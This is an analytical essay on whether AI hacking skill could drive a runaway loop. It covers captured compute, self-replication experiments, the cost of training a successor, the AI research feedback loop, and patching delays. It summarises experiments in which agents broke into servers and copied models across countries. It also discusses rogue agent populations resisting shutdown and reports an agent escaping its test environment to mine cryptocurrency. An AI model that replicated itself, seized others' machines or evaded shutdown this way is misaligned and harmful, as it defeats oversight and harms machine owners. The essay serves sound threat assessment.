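| Effect of 1% more compute on ability (e) | Source of the figure | m needed for a runaway | Growth in captured compute needed for each doubling of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Invented example | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| 0.25% | Invented example | 4 | 16-fold |
| 0.76% | GPT-5.3 Codex with a larger token budget | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |

At the measured value of 0.76, captured compute has to grow more than 1.3 times as fast as hacking ability, in percentage terms. This is only an illustration, because the 0.76 comes from one model, is probably too high, and applies to longer attempts at a task, whereas captured machines mostly allow more attempts at once. If the true value were half as large, m, the ratio of the two growth rates, would have to be about 2.6.

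The condition also assumes that the attacker has only captured computers. If captured machines make up a share s of the total, capturing 1% more of them adds only s percent to the total, and the gain falls to m × s × e. Someone with 100 chips who captured 900 more would have s = 0.9 and would need m to be about 1.5. A developer with a million chips that captured 10,000 more would need m to be above 130. The loop is strongest for attackers who start with almost no computers, and these attackers are also the furthest behind the leading developers.

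An attacker could use captured computers to run an existing model for longer or to train a better one. Running a model for longer improves its results, but that improvement disappears if the owners take the computers back. Training is more worrying because it produces a file that the attacker can keep after losing the computers, though it also requires much more computing power.

### Copying a model onto another machine

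Early tests of the first link examined its parts separately. RepliBench (Black et al., 2025) covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. But a model that passed each of four stages half the time would get through all four only about 6% of the time, so separate scores can make the whole process look easier than it is.

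Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another, then told the agent to break in, copy an AI model and its scaffolding to the second machine, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered queries. Each target had one common, easily exploited flaw and no defences.

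| Model | Runs in which it did not refuse | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The two Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at copying Qwen, not itself. Opus 4.6 could start a population, but every copy would be a Qwen model with a much lower success rate.

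The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, and nearly all of it came from improvement in the ordinary technical work of transferring and starting a large program, rather than in hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got the weights onto it in only 8, compared with 35 of 36 for Opus 4.6. On these easy targets, the number of working copies per attempt rose fourteenfold while skill at breaking in, already near its maximum, did not improve. We can't estimate m from this experiment because hacking ability hardly varied. It does suggest that part of the growth in the first link has come from a skill other than hacking, and that this part will run out as success approaches 100%.

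Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one trial, they gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, using a different flaw each time. The last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

Repeated trials with the larger Qwen model show that such a chain is far from reliable. The model succeeded 19% of the time at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, so a chain would complete all three at the first try about once in a thousand times. The copies took control of their targets more often than the original had (in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64%), but they failed more often at setting up the next copy. The targets and their flaws differed between stages, so the lower success rates don't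 show that the copies were worse than the original.

If each copy makes four attempts and one in three succeeds, R is 1.33, which is above the threshold for spreading, though a line that starts from one copy would still die out about 43% of the time. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median time organisations take to detect an intruder, ten days. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, so R would stay above 1 unless the success rate on real networks fell below about 0.4%, which is about one-eightieth of the rate on Palisade's.

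### Real networks

Real systems may well be that hard to break into. Air and colleagues list several reasons why their success rates would not carry over to them. Real systems have firewalls, limits on repeated requests and software that looks for intruders. The test applications also stored login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need further steps. The instructions named the target, whereas an agent on the internet would have to find one.

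The target also needs GPUs, the chips that run AI models, with enough memory for the copy. Few computers reachable over the internet have them. Air and colleagues think that finding machines with suitable chips and an exploitable flaw is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread. Suppose that 1% of the machines an agent tried had suitable chips, that it could break into one in ten of those, and that a third of those break-ins produced a copy. Then only one attempt in 3,000 would succeed. These figures are invented, but they show how a few ordinary obstacles can more than cancel out a factor of 80.

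The obstacles will probably shrink. The smaller Qwen model runs on a single A100, an older AI chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. More servers also have GPUs each year. Nobody had trained any of the tested models to replicate, and Air and colleagues did not tune their scaffolding for replication.

The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* are less impressed by the result than the headline might suggest. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, describes the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls it "a worm with a planner attached", though he thinks the pace of improvement is new. Several are more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar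 attacks than about AI spreading by itself.

They also object that large models are too bulky to spread like worms, and that moving them would create suspicious traffic. The larger Qwen model takes up 119 gigabytes, which can be sent over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in 16 minutes. That is slow for a worm but not much of a barrier. Moving large models is also routine in places with suitable chips, as Air and colleagues point out, so the traffic may not stand out there.

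The objection is much stronger for the best models. Watkins thinks that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it would need too many resources. A model with 10 trillion weights, a plausible size for the largest model of 2026, would take up 5,000 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. Copying it over the same connection would take 11 hours, and just holding it in memory would require 63 chips of 80 gigabytes each. The models that can spread most easily are therefore the weaker ones, which captured computers would have to improve the most.

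### The price of a better model

Palisade's experiment did not train the copies, so they were at best as capable as the original. Improving a model takes additional computing power, and the amount varies enormously with the kind of improvement.

The smallest example is the Princeton experiment, which used 8 GPU-hours to get a narrow gain on hacking puzzles. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, says that fine-tuning a moderately sized model (training an existing model further on a particular kind of task) might take thousands of GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, at a cost of about $490 million, to train Grok 4, a frontier model, from scratch in 2025. That estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, so it could be off by a lot.

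| Improvement | GPU-hours | Time on 100 captured chips |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow gain on hacking puzzles | 8 | 5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, if it takes 5,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 | 2 days |
| A new model on the scale of Grok 4 | 246 million | 281 years |

Theft is hardly worthwhile for the first of these, since anyone can rent the chips for less than the price of a meal out. It could matter for the second, because an attacker with a hundred captured chips could fine-tune a model every few days and keep the result. This is the most concerning version of the compute loop. But the loop would then depend on self-training, whose gains usually shrink from round to round, and extra chips would speed up the rounds without increasing the gain from each.

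A thief could escape those limits by training a larger model, but success would depend mainly on the number of chips available. No developer has published the training compute of its best 2026 model. Speculative outside estimates for Anthropic's Mythos models range from about 1 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. If training the Mythos models yielded as many operations per chip-hour as training Grok 4, 1 × 10²⁷ operations would take roughly 490 million H100-hours.

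| H100 chips, all working together | Grok 4 (2025) | A model of 10²⁷ operations (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 100,000 | 103 days | 205 days |
| 1.5 million | 7 days | 14 days |

The last row matches the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *Trends in AI* also reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a thief who spent 2.8 years reproducing Grok 4 would finish when leading developers were using about 90 times as much compute as when the thief started. Epoch AI has estimated that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because chips and methods improve so fast that starting later gives better results. Finishing Grok 4 in nine months would take about 37,000 chips.

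Even these figures leave out the compute developers use for the many experiments they run before settling on a final design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. An AI using captured computers could skip some of these experiments by copying published methods, but it would have to run its own to get ahead of the developers.

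An AI attacker might do better to steal money than to capture computers. Ee and colleagues cite an estimate that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That would pay for four training runs the size of Grok 4's, at $490 million each. The attacker could rent or buy its own machines instead of trying to keep control of other people's. But buying 100,000 advanced chips is much harder than buying a few dozen, because such a large order attracts attention and sellers can refuse it.

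### Scattered chips

The training times above assume that all the chips work together in one place. Captured machines would mostly be in different places, linked by ordinary connections, and large models train poorly on such hardware.

In each step of training, every machine works through a different batch of examples and calculates how the weights should change. The machines then combine their results before they begin the next step. For a model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, every machine must send 54 gigabytes per step. A 400-gigabit link in a data centre carries that in about a second. A 1-gigabit connection takes more than seven minutes, so the transfers for 100,000 steps would take 500 days.

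Researchers have partly solved this problem by letting each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before they all combine their results. Combining results once every 500 steps would cut the wait from 500 days to one. The machines' copies of the model diverge in between and may learn less from the same amount of work, but slow connections alone do not rule out training on scattered machines.

Memory is harder to get around. In a common set-up, full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips have to store running calculations alongside the model. The 27-billion-weight model needs 432 gigabytes, or six 80-gigabyte chips, although a single chip can run it. Fine-tuning only a small part of the model needs far less. The 10-trillion-weight model needs 160,000 gigabytes, or 2,000 chips with very fast links between them. An attacker who captured two chips in each of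 a thousand places would have enough chips but couldn't train the model on them, because the links between the places would be too slow.

Machines that share the work of running a large model pass on only some tens of kilobytes for each token, while training requires them to exchange many gigabytes at each step. Scattered machines are therefore much better suited to running more copies of a model than to training a better one, so most of the compute loop's gain has to come from what those copies can do.

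The machines that are suitable for training belong to a small number of companies. Five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates how much the leading developers were using at that time:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (equivalent number of H100s) |
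|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

An attacker who captured 10,000 chips would have less than 2% of the compute that the smallest of these developers used. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If that growth continued, the attacker would have to quadruple the captured compute every year to keep the same ratio to OpenAI's.

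Chips are still vulnerable when they are concentrated in the hands of a few large companies. Those companies can afford good security teams, but a successful break-in at one of their data centres could yield far more computing power than thousands of small break-ins. Developers also rent much of their hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, so a chip's safety can depend on the customer's security as well as the owner's. Because the chips are concentrated, an attacker may gain almost nothing from getting better at hacking until it can break into a large, well-guarded centre and hold it for weeks. This resembles the threshold in Wei Dai's argument, except that the attacker would have to capture one of the best-protected sites in the world.

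Ee and colleagues consider a shortcut in which a rogue AI breaks into a company or government project and interferes with the training already under way there, instead of collecting its own chips. This would give it access to the project's chips, data and expert work. The researchers think this might be more practical than training a successor on captured machines, but possible only if the project were relatively insecure.

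### What an agent could improve by itself

The IAPS report deals with highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which do not yet exist. Such an agent could plan and carry out whole hacking campaigns without human supervision, at the level of about ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million on one operation. Ee and colleagues expect states to develop the first ones. They also ask how an agent that had lost contact with its operators could get better at its work.

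They divide the possible improvements into two groups. The first, runtime improvements, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The agent can rewrite its scaffolding, take longer to reason, share discoveries among its copies, or run more copies. These methods need little specialist knowledge, and better scaffolding can sometimes make an older model outperform a newer one. But they mostly bring out abilities the model already has, so running more copies won't supply knowledge of a subject that the model lacks.

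Extra copies help with a search for flaws much more than they help with a long sequence of steps inside one network. More reasoning time brings diminishing returns, and on stolen machines it also makes the agent easier to notice. In the loop, e may be fairly high for the first few captured machines and then fall.

Training-time improvements change the weights and could achieve more. They include fine-tuning, training small specialised models to imitate the main one, and building a successor. The agent would need suitable data as well as compute. A model that learns something new can also get worse at what it already knew, and a failed change could expose the operation. Ee and colleagues therefore expect operators to make most improvements in their own laboratories and send out updated versions.

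Their initial analysis is that a rogue agent could not plausibly train a more capable successor with present methods, mainly because of the cost. They add that the agent could not be sure the successor would share its goals. It would face the same alignment problem as human developers, with fewer resources to solve it, so an agent that cared about its goals might hesitate to build a system more capable than itself.

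Improvements that need less compute could still make a rogue agent dangerous. But AI companies can use the same methods on far more chips, so Ee and colleagues think a rogue agent would narrow the gap with them only in unusual conditions, such as a coordinated pause in development. The compute loop is therefore a larger worry if leading developers have slowed down.

Ee and colleagues roughly estimate that these agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They assume that an agent would need to complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, and they extend two trends to that point. In METR's software tests, the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which gives late 2028. In AISI's hacking tests, it doubles every eight months, which gives the second quarter of 2030. AISI has since shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would bring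 the later date forward to spring 2028. Ee and colleagues warn that neither set of tasks measures skills such as coordinating many agents or staying secure for months, and the agents would not be feasible until the slowest of the necessary skills had developed.

### Whether a rogue population could grow

An agent that can survive without its operators can cause trouble even if it never improves. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat from people who use AI as a tool. Part of the concern is control, since Air and colleagues observe that no single switch can turn off all the copies once they are running in many places.

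Models' ability to replicate has improved quickly. AISI found that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Models have tried to copy themselves in other experiments, mostly after researchers set up a situation that encouraged it. An agent that diverts compute may not use it for copies or training. Scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency, according to Live Science.

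Ee and colleagues think loss of control is unlikely with the earliest autonomous hacking agents. A rogue agent would have to pay for or capture its own computers, keep to its goals while its behaviour drifted, and resist every attempt to disable it. Early agents might run out of resources. Later ones might settle into a stable population, which Ee and colleagues compare to cockroaches. The agents would be common on badly protected machines and hard to eliminate, but constant effort would hold them in check. The average R would be about 1, so the population would not grow.

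Some people who study the problem think that agents of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate even if governments made a serious effort, much as hacker networks have been. The same people doubt that such agents could hold 5% of the world's GPUs, because they expect governments and companies to shut the agents out of most of the supply and guard new chips more carefully over time. A population of agents could therefore be very hard to destroy but still far too small to compete with a leading developer.

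At the end of 2025, 5% of the world's AI compute was probably more than 600,000 H100-equivalents. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million between them, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, which would put the world total above 12 million. A rogue population with 5% of that total would have had as much compute as SpaceXAI. If the chips were all in one place, it could have trained a Grok 4 in about 17 days. With 0.1% of the total, or about 12,000 chips, the same training run would have taken more than two years, even in one place.

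The strongest reason to think this could change is that training might come to need much less compute. Ee and colleagues single out continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work without a full round of retraining. Models trained this way now tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. If researchers solved that problem, a rogue agent could use captured computers to make lasting improvements to itself without a giant data centre, and each improvement could help it capture more computers. That would raise e and weaken the argument that training needs too much compute. The developers would have the same method, several million chips and no need to hide, although safety checks might slow their use of it.

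## Whether better hacking would speed up AI research

Developers already own or rent the chips that an intruder would have to steal, so the research loop, in which AI helps build better AI, can run without hacking. Hacking ability would matter to this loop only if it sped up AI research. It could do that through skills that hacking shares with programming, theft of another developer's weights or methods, or security practice environments that also make a model a better general agent.

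### Finding faults in code

Someone looking for a vulnerability reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it might go wrong, and runs it to find out. Debugging takes much the same work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, a job that would normally take a person two or three days. Claude also checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

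Hacking skills apply to only part of AI research, such as tracking down faults. If that took a fifth of the working time on an AI project, doing it twice as fast would speed up the whole project by 11%, and doing it instantly would speed it up by 25%. A developer could get much of this gain by training the AI on ordinary programming instead.

Models that are good at hacking tend to be good at programming, and the time horizons for the two have grown at similar rates. Part of that similarity may come from overlap between the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its "software" horizon already includes some hacking.

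### Stolen weights and methods

Theft would help a developer most if it were behind its rivals. Stolen weights would give it a rival's current model, and stolen methods would help it build the next one. But a developer six months behind the leader would gain about six months, and couldn't gain more from theft until the leader had made more progress. The leader has little to gain from stealing older models. Theft could therefore narrow the gap between developers without improving the best model.

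There are exceptions. Two developers at the same level might each have made discoveries the other lacks, and a thief who combined them could move ahead of both. A thief with many more chips than the victim might also get more out of the victim's methods. In both cases, the thief would then have to return to research to make further progress.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the methods are worth. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redacted information could do that, a few pages of text could be valuable to a rival, and an intruder could copy them far more easily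 than thousands of gigabytes of weights. But a company has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret even if they would save a rival only a few weeks.

### Practice that teaches more than hacking

Long cyberattacks and AI research both require a model to form hypotheses, run experiments, build tools and recover from mistakes. Practising these skills on simulated networks might therefore make a model a better researcher. Developers can provide a lot of this practice because they can check exactly whether a model has succeeded at a security task.

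Nobody appears to have tested directly whether better hacking would speed up AI research. Muzsai and colleagues checked only whether practice on code-breaking carried over to other security puzzles. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, and suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. If practice on one kind of task carried over strongly to others, progress on WeirdML V2 should have sped up too, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be sure of detecting a change.

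Even if skills learned from security tasks carry over to AI research, a developer could use the same chips to train on programming tasks, which are closer to that research. Adding security tasks would speed up the research only if they taught some of the skills it needs better than programming tasks do.

A clear test would be to train one copy of a model on security tasks and another on programming tasks, using the same compute for each, and compare how well they do AI research. Without such a test, this is the most uncertain of the three channels.

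### Forethought's model of the research loop

How much these contributions would matter depends on the strength of the feedback loop they feed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, imagine a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally able and think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, but better software gives it more AI labour, which improves the software further.

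The outcome depends heavily on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the AI researchers have done 100 units of work so far and now do 100 a year. After a year the total will have doubled to 200, and doubling it again will take another 200 units.

- If r is 1, software has doubled. The researchers now do 200 units a year, so the next doubling of effort also takes a year.
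- If r is 2, software has doubled twice. The researchers do 400 units a year and need only six months.
- If r is 0.5, software has improved by 41%. The researchers do 141 units a year and need about 17 months.

Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. (The example updates the workforce only once per doubling, to keep the arithmetic simple.) In the full model, each doubling of software takes

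2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The number p is lower if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, or if extra labour achieves little without extra chips. The table uses p = 0.3 as an example, keeps r constant, and starts with a doubling that takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 59 months |
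| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8.6 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 5.6 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, which Davidson and Houlden count as three years of AI progress at the recent rate.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. The 60% follows almost directly from the range, because they spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, and 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1. The 60% is therefore only as reliable as the range, and they say that guesswork influenced their results.

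They also estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This second figure depends less on r than it may seem to. They expect full automation to initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, a sixfold speed-up would fit three years of progress into one even without further acceleration.

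The acceleration might also be short. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit, and they lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after five or six doublings, when software is about 45 times better than at the start. Progress would then begin to slow, though from a very high speed.

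### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company has 1,000 chips and each experiment uses ten of them for a week, it can run only 100 experiments a week, so extra AI researchers would add very little. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms by much more than a factor of ten.

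Davidson and Houlden do allow for this problem. Leaving out constants, their formula is

research input = L^α × C^(1 − α)

where L is labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, 900 times as much labour produces only 30 times as much research input. But the formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a lack of chips, at a steadily worse rate. If research has steps that nobody can do without more chips, the formula will overestimate progress, and it will do so most when AI labour is plentiful.

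Their reply would be strongest if better researchers could learn more from each experiment. Such researchers could pick more informative experiments, stop hopeless ones early and predict some results without running the experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, which is part of what researchers call "research taste".

In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the model being evaluated designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. They used eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, calculated how much compute the best expert on each task had needed, and compared the models with that figure.

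The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is good evidence against a fixed compute bottleneck, because a researcher who needs half as many chip-hours can do twice as much with the same chips. But the quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible. If the last tenth of an expert's score took half of their computing time, a slightly better model could save a lot of compute without scoring much higher.

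The tasks were also easier to score than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The strongest humans repeated experiments to check whether small gains were noise, but models rarely did. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human submissions did either. This result is therefore better evidence about the tasks than about a difference between models and people.

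Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains itself if research effort rises by more than 0.154 for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated a rise of about 0.09, roughly 60% of that threshold, without counting research taste. Including taste could put the loop above the threshold over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money goes to human researchers, the loop passes the threshold only under favourable assumptions.

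### Evidence from inside the companies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median respondent in a survey of 130 research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

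The progress is uneven, as one test shows. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task is ideal for current models because the goal and the score are fixed in advance.

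Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. A second model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the models would win about 42% of the time overall. The 20% figure, which Anthropic put in a footnote, matters a great deal because a model running its own project would face both kinds of moment with nothing to indicate which was which.

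*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's outside measurements of public models. Time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best models reached 50% success on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. Those tasks had checkable answers, and the models did worse where success required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

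METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that contribution.

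This is the best evidence so far that the research loop is already operating. It doesn't establish that the loop gain is above 1, because a loop with a lower gain could also raise progress to a higher but steady speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview could explain the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how strong that finding is.

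The companies' own expectations are also ambitious. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, estimated a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. People at these companies see data that others don't, but they also have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

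### A sceptical reading of the same data

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a working laboratory. Naam extrapolated METR's trend to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

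The figures differ partly because they are defined differently. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon, which would correspond to about 7 hours at 80% under the simple curve used earlier, still about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR also times people who are new to a project, and an experienced OpenAI researcher would finish many of the same tasks sooner. Neither point explains why, as Naam reports, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the test trends predicted.

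Other figures from OpenAI suggest that unreliability is a large part of the problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So they succeed about half the time on tasks more than ten times as long as the ones they complete 80% of the time. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. An agent that fails unpredictably on short tasks needs a person to check its work, and that checking limits how fast the loop can run.

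Statistical criticisms of METR's chart do less to weaken the claim that progress is fast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so models passed through that range with little real improvement. Today's best models are well beyond that range, so this can't explain their recent progress.

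The sceptics' evidence is stronger against the claim that AI can already do research alone than against the claim that its contribution is growing. Even agents that fail half the time can make a company much more productive if people can check the results with little effort.

### Cause or symptom

Hacking ability seems to rise with the AI research loop much more than it drives that loop. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at both finding vulnerabilities and speeding up training code, as we would expect if the model had improved generally.

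Hacking skill also helps least with the slowest parts of AI research. Better hacking might improve programming and debugging, but AI already does those well. At Anthropic, models write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Choosing goals, judging results and finding enough chips for experiments now slow research more than programming does, and hacking helps little with any of them unless it leads to a theft large enough to matter.

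If this conclusion is wrong, the most likely reason is that security practice improves skills that AI research also needs. If long attacks on simulated networks taught models to plan and judge evidence much better than programming tasks do, hacking could help drive the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Current evidence gives little reason to expect an effect that large.

A runaway in hacking would therefore most likely result from a runaway in AI development as a whole. It could be an early sign of one, because success at hacking can be checked exactly and hacking needs less of the judgement that models still lack. Hacking ability might start to double faster and faster while AI systems still needed people to choose their research projects.

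## Whether defenders can repair software in time

To break into other people's computers, an attacker needs flaws that the owners have not yet repaired, however fast hacking ability rises. Repair takes four stages: somebody discovers the flaw, the software's maintainers write a patch, they release it, and the owner of each affected computer installs it. An attacker only has to discover the flaw and write an exploit. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what the maintainers changed.

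AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to find flaws, and it helps with writing patches. But to install a patch, people still have to find out what software they run, check that the patch breaks nothing and choose a time to restart. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, quotes Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence has not sped up. This slightly understates defenders' progress, since they also use AI to find flaws, but it describes installation well.

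### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Some security experts call October 2026 "Black October". Lake's list of the month's disclosures includes criminals attacking with AI tools, AI agents doing things nobody had authorised, and human error. The most serious disclosure was of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

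The worse of the two occurred when a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-built data behind and later treat it as complete. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing something else, but nobody then knew how to turn the problem into an attack. The security team found several possible fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on one, and the Foundation calls the resulting delay "a structural failure".

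| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could exploit the memory flaw |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 25 September | Maintainers put forward a fix |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
| 20 October | Details leak, and PHP brings the release forward by a day |
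| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes builds containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaws as under active attack |

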